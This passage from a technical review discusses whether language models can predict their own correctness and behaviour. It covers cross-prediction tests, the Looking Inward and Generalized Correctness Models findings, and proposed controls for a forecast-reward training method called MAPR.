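| Additional updates strengthen existing habits | Gain | Similar gain | Similar gain |
| Additional computing is enough | No gain | No gain | No gain |

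The forecasts should cover only the pass rate, because MAPR's length and concept rewards tend to rise with accuracy even when the predictions don't improve. The other model should succeed on different problems from the model being trained, or their pass rates will be nearly the same. Another version that forecasts without reasoning first would help separate self-knowledge from planning and hidden practice.

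The model can't predict shuffled pass rates from the problem, so it may learn to write a short forecast with the same number every time. All eight forecasts for a problem would then earn the same reward and produce no update. Researchers could avoid this by adding another version that calculates the real forecast rewards and shuffles them among each problem's eight forecasts, as Gwak and Ritter suggest for their bonuses.

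The experiment should include at least Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, since Shao and colleagues advise testing training methods on several model families. The test problems should be newer than the models' training data or freshly generated, like the arithmetic problems of Wu and colleagues. Each version would also need several training runs. If the scores of runs of the same version had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, five runs of each would give a standard error of about 0.95 points for the difference between two versions. That would be enough to detect a gain as large as MAPR's, but not the one-point gains reported for most of the other methods.

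## Whether the model learns about itself or about the task

A model can predict its own results well without having learned anything about itself. Suppose models A and B each solve 60 of 100 problems, including 50 that both solve. Both fail on 30, so their results agree on 80. Someone who had only B's results could predict A's with 80% accuracy. We can test whether A has learned anything specific to itself only on the 20 problems where their results differ.

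Training on self-prediction may therefore mostly teach a model which problems are hard for models in general. In that case, any gain in accuracy would come from what it learned about the problems, which it could also have learned from another model's results.

Much of what a forecast has to capture is common to all models. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (Kim and Moon, 2026) compared 27 open models that answer questions about images. Across 11 kinds of task, the difficulty that all models shared accounted for 44% of the variation in accuracy, and differences in the models' overall accuracy accounted for 36%. The remaining 20% reflected the particular strengths and weaknesses of individual models.

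### The cross-prediction test

In a cross-prediction test, researchers train model A to predict its own results and train model B on the same record of A's results. Both then predict A's results on new questions. If A predicts them more accurately, it has probably used something that isn't in the record, such as its own internal activity. If B is just as accurate, the test gives no evidence that A has special access to itself.

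A stronger model may win simply because it learns more from the same examples, so the test should run in both directions. Let $s_{XY}$ be the accuracy with which model X predicts model Y. The average advantage of predicting oneself is

$$\tfrac12\bigl[(s_{AA}-s_{BA})+(s_{BB}-s_{AB})\bigr].$$

If A is simply a better predictor, that raises both $s_{AA}$ and $s_{AB}$ and cancels out.

Another version of the test keeps the predictor the same and changes whose results it trains on. One copy of A trains on A's results and another on B's, and both predict A's performance. Comparing them shows how much A learns from its own results that it wouldn't learn from another model's. The control proposed for MAPR would take this form.

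### Predicting one's own behaviour

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) found a large advantage for self-prediction, but its models predicted what they would say, not whether it would be correct. The researchers showed a model a prompt, such as the start of a sentence or a number sequence, and asked about a simple property of the reply it would give, like its second character or whether the next number would be even. The model had to answer without writing any reasoning. The researchers trained each model on 30,000 examples from six datasets and tested it on six others.

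Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, trained on Llama's record, reached only 31.8%. GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy, and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%. Self-prediction was more accurate by an average of nearly 15 percentage points. More examples did not close the gap, because GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000.

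Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned the self-predicting GPT-4o on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to change its behaviour, without giving it new practice at self-prediction. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. A model that had only memorised its earlier behaviour would not have adjusted its predictions in this way.

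They suggest that the model simulates itself. Asked for the second character of its continuation of "Near the summits of Mount", model A might internally produce "Fuji" and then read off the "u". Model B would produce its own continuation, which may be different. On this account, A predicts better because it has the same weights as the model it predicts, and it needs no general knowledge of its strengths and weaknesses.

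The advantage disappeared on harder questions. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they had to predict the length of a reply, the sentiment of a film review they would write or the name of a story's main character. They also had no advantage in predicting whether they would change an answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%. These failures give reason to doubt that the result extends to mathematics solutions thousands of tokens long, although MAPR's models, unlike Binder and colleagues', can reason before they forecast.

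### Predicting one's own correctness

In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) found that two models had almost no advantage in predicting their own correctness. The researchers recorded which questions Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B answered correctly on MMLU, a collection of exam questions from many academic subjects. Each model then learned to predict both records from the questions alone. Llama predicted its own results with 69.35% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 69.0%, a difference of about 12 predictions on a test set of about 3,500 questions. The two models also predicted Qwen's results about equally well.

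However, this test was unlikely to reveal an advantage. Llama answers about 66% of MMLU questions correctly, so a model that always predicted success would be right about 66% of the time. Both models beat that by only about three points. They may have learned little about Llama, in which case their tie is weak evidence about whether Llama has special access to itself. AUROC would be a better way to compare them.

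When the models could also see the answers, Qwen predicted both records better than Llama. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen knowing more about the subjects, since it answers 72% of the questions correctly. Knowing the subject apparently helped a model judge a finished answer more than having written that answer did.

With the answers visible, a copy of Qwen3-8B trained on the records of eight models predicted Gemma 3 27B's results with an AUROC of 0.865, compared with 0.811 for a copy trained only on Gemma's record. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 0.890 and 0.857. Telling the predictor which model had written an answer made no meaningful difference. The predictor trained on eight records had about eight times as many examples, so the comparison doesn't show that another model's record is as useful as the target's own. But much of what the predictor learned from one model's mistakes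 must have applied to the others.

There is some evidence on the other side. Kadavath and colleagues ran an early cross-prediction test of correctness on models at about the level of GPT-3, and Binder and colleagues describe the results as mixed but generally positive.

### Overall level and particular weaknesses

Kim and Moon's training experiment distinguishes between a model's overall accuracy and the kinds of task at which it is unusually good or bad. They asked models what percentage of 100 new questions of a given kind, such as counting objects or reading charts, they would answer correctly. They trained three models on their own past accuracy, and trained copies on the accuracy of another model that had similar overall accuracy but different strengths. They then tested the predictions on kinds of task left out of the training.

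To measure knowledge of particular strengths, Kim and Moon remove the difficulty that all models share. Let $y_k$ be the model's accuracy on kind $k$, $p_k$ its prediction, and $R_k$ the average accuracy of the other models. They fit two straight lines,

$$y_k=\alpha+\beta R_k+e_k, \qquad p_k=\alpha'+\beta' R_k+d_k ,$$

and calculate the correlation between the leftovers $e_k$ and $d_k$. A model that predicts only from shared difficulty gets a correlation of zero. One of the three models, GLM-4.6V-Flash, got 76% of questions about small details in large images right, 8 points above its line, but its prediction was 4 points below the line for its predictions. It failed to anticipate one of its greatest strengths.

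In the table, "overestimate" is the average prediction minus the actual accuracy, in points. "Correct choices" is the percentage of the time the model correctly said which of two unfamiliar kinds it would do better on. Pairs that differed more in accuracy count more toward this percentage.

| Model | Trained on | Overestimate | Correct choices | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Nothing | +15.6 | 48 | +0.08 |
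| | Own accuracy | +2.3 | 53 | −0.49 |
| | Another model's | −7.5 | 61 | −0.31 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Nothing | +12.8 | 57 | +0.12 |
| | Own accuracy | −0.9 | 48 | −0.11 |
| | Another model's | −9.1 | 63 | −0.11 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | Nothing | +14.8 | 50 | −0.01 |
| | Own accuracy | +0.2 | 68 | +0.36 |
| | Another model's | +7.6 | 52 | +0.40 |

Training on their own accuracy taught the models how accurate they were overall. In the other condition, Qwen and Gemma trained on the accuracy of GLM, a less accurate model, and came to underestimate themselves, while GLM trained on the accuracy of a more accurate model and continued to overestimate itself. But a model can match its predictions to its overall accuracy just by lowering them all by about the same amount, which improves calibration but not discrimination.

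The models did not learn which kinds of task were hard for them. Two of the three were better at choosing between kinds of task after training on another model's accuracy than after training on their own. Choosing the kind on which other models did better would have been right at least 94% of the time. GLM's correlation with its own strengths rose, but it rose about as much after training on the accuracy of a model that tended to be strong where GLM was weak, so GLM's own record can't explain the rise.

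The training may have been too limited to teach a model its weaknesses. Each run covered only 21 to 25 kinds of task and a larger set of image conditions, such as blur and low resolution. By comparison, in a MAPR run the model practices forecasting on about 40,000 separate problems.

Information about a model's particular strengths was available once it started solving. Kim and Moon had 26 models answer five questions of each kind, without feedback, and averaged the probability that each model assigned to its own replies. This average had a mean correlation of 0.26 with the model's particular strengths, compared with 0.12 for forecasts. Other models' probabilities on the same questions had about zero correlation with those strengths. When the models stated their confidence right after answering, the correlation was only 0.13, so the stated confidence left out much of the information in the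 probabilities. Training a model to judge its answers could therefore use information about itself that a forecast made before it starts solving would miss.

### How far the skill spreads

If confidence training taught a model to recognise its own uncertainty, the improvement should appear in any format that asks about that uncertainty. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B on two formats in *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models* (2025). In the rating format, the model answered a question and gave its confidence from 0 to 1. In the comparison format, it saw two questions and chose the one it was more likely to answer correctly.

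The skill transferred to new subjects but not reliably between ratings and comparisons. Training GPT-4.1-mini on ratings for academic, mathematics and trivia questions raised the AUROC of its ratings on medical questions from 0.71 to 0.75. After training on comparisons instead, the AUROC was 0.69. Training on ratings didn't reliably improve comparisons either. Training on both formats raised the AUROC of the medical ratings to 0.79 and also improved GPT-4.1-mini's comparisons. The combined training also improved Llama's ratings, but its comparisons were no better than after training on comparisons alone.

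Steyvers and colleagues found that accuracy barely changed on average after training. For models trained on all three subjects, average accuracy over six sets of questions changed by between −1.3 and +1.8 percentage points, depending on the model and the format. Some individual changes were much larger. Llama's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose from 38% to 45% after it was trained to give ratings on that set. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 21% to 6% after it was trained to give ratings only on trivia.

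Llama's gain isn't good evidence of transfer, because the rating examples also trained it to give its own most common answer, the one a vote among its attempts would pick. The comparison examples are a cleaner test because they contained no answers. Training on comparisons alone raised average accuracy by 0.5 points for GPT-4.1-mini and 1.0 for Llama, though accuracy rose on some sets and fell on others.

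Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested a wider range of questions about a model's own behaviour. For example, a model had to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change its answer, or how often its code would contain a certain feature. They scored each model by how much its predictions beat a simple rule that ignores the particular example. If they had used raw accuracy, a model whose answer changes on 5% of examples could have scored 95% by always predicting no change.

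Reinforcement learning on all the question types together raised the average score of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B on datasets excluded from training. Training on one type often helped with others, but unevenly. The gains from supervised fine-tuning on the same data did not transfer reliably. This may partly explain why Steyvers and colleagues, who used supervised fine-tuning, saw so little transfer between formats.

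Zeng and colleagues' main results are scores on these questions, not accuracy on ordinary tasks, although an appendix covers the loss of general abilities. Most of the training used a record of how the model behaved before training. Updating the record during training made no significant difference, which suggests that the model's ordinary answers did not change much.

### Behaviour and correctness as targets

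Binder and colleagues found a large advantage for self-prediction and Xiao and colleagues found almost none, but the two teams asked for different things. A model's chance of answering correctly is

$$P(\text{correct})=\sum_x P_A(x)\,\mathbb{1}[x \text{ is right}],$$

where $P_A(x)$ is the probability that model A gives answer $x$. Access to its own workings can tell A which answers it is likely to give, but not which of them are right. Binder and colleagues make the same distinction between the two targets.

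Suppose a model assigns high probability to Sydney being the capital of Australia. It can correctly predict that it will answer "Sydney" and still wrongly predict that this answer will be correct. A second model, trained well enough to answer "Canberra", may fail to predict the first model's answer but can mark it wrong when shown it. This would explain why Qwen judged Llama's answers more accurately than Llama did.

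Self-knowledge can still help indirectly, because a model that gives different answers on different attempts is more likely to be wrong. Steyvers and colleagues used this in the comparison format by training models to pick the question they answered more consistently. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-4.1-mini's score for picking the more consistent question rose from 0.57 to 0.72, where 0.5 is chance. Its score for picking the question it answered correctly rose less, from 0.55 to 0.64. Consistency is a fact about the model's behaviour and only a rough guide to correctness.

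Models don't always predict their own behaviour better than other models do, though. Zeng and colleagues trained models to predict how often an edit would change an answer, and Qwen3-8B predicted Llama's changes better than Llama did. Self-prediction did have an advantage when they compared Qwen3-8B with GPT-OSS-20B. Like the "Are you sure?" test, this task involves two replies, one before the edit and one after. Models may have a clear advantage only when they can work out a single short reply internally. This would also explain the failures on film reviews and stories, but no experiment here tests it directly.

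MAPR rewards a model for forecasting its pass rate, which is the share of its attempts at a problem that are correct. The model could earn much of that reward by learning how often it succeeds overall and recognising problems that most models find hard. Its reasoning before the forecast might also show where it is unsure, but another model of similar ability could often find the same difficulties by working on the same problem.
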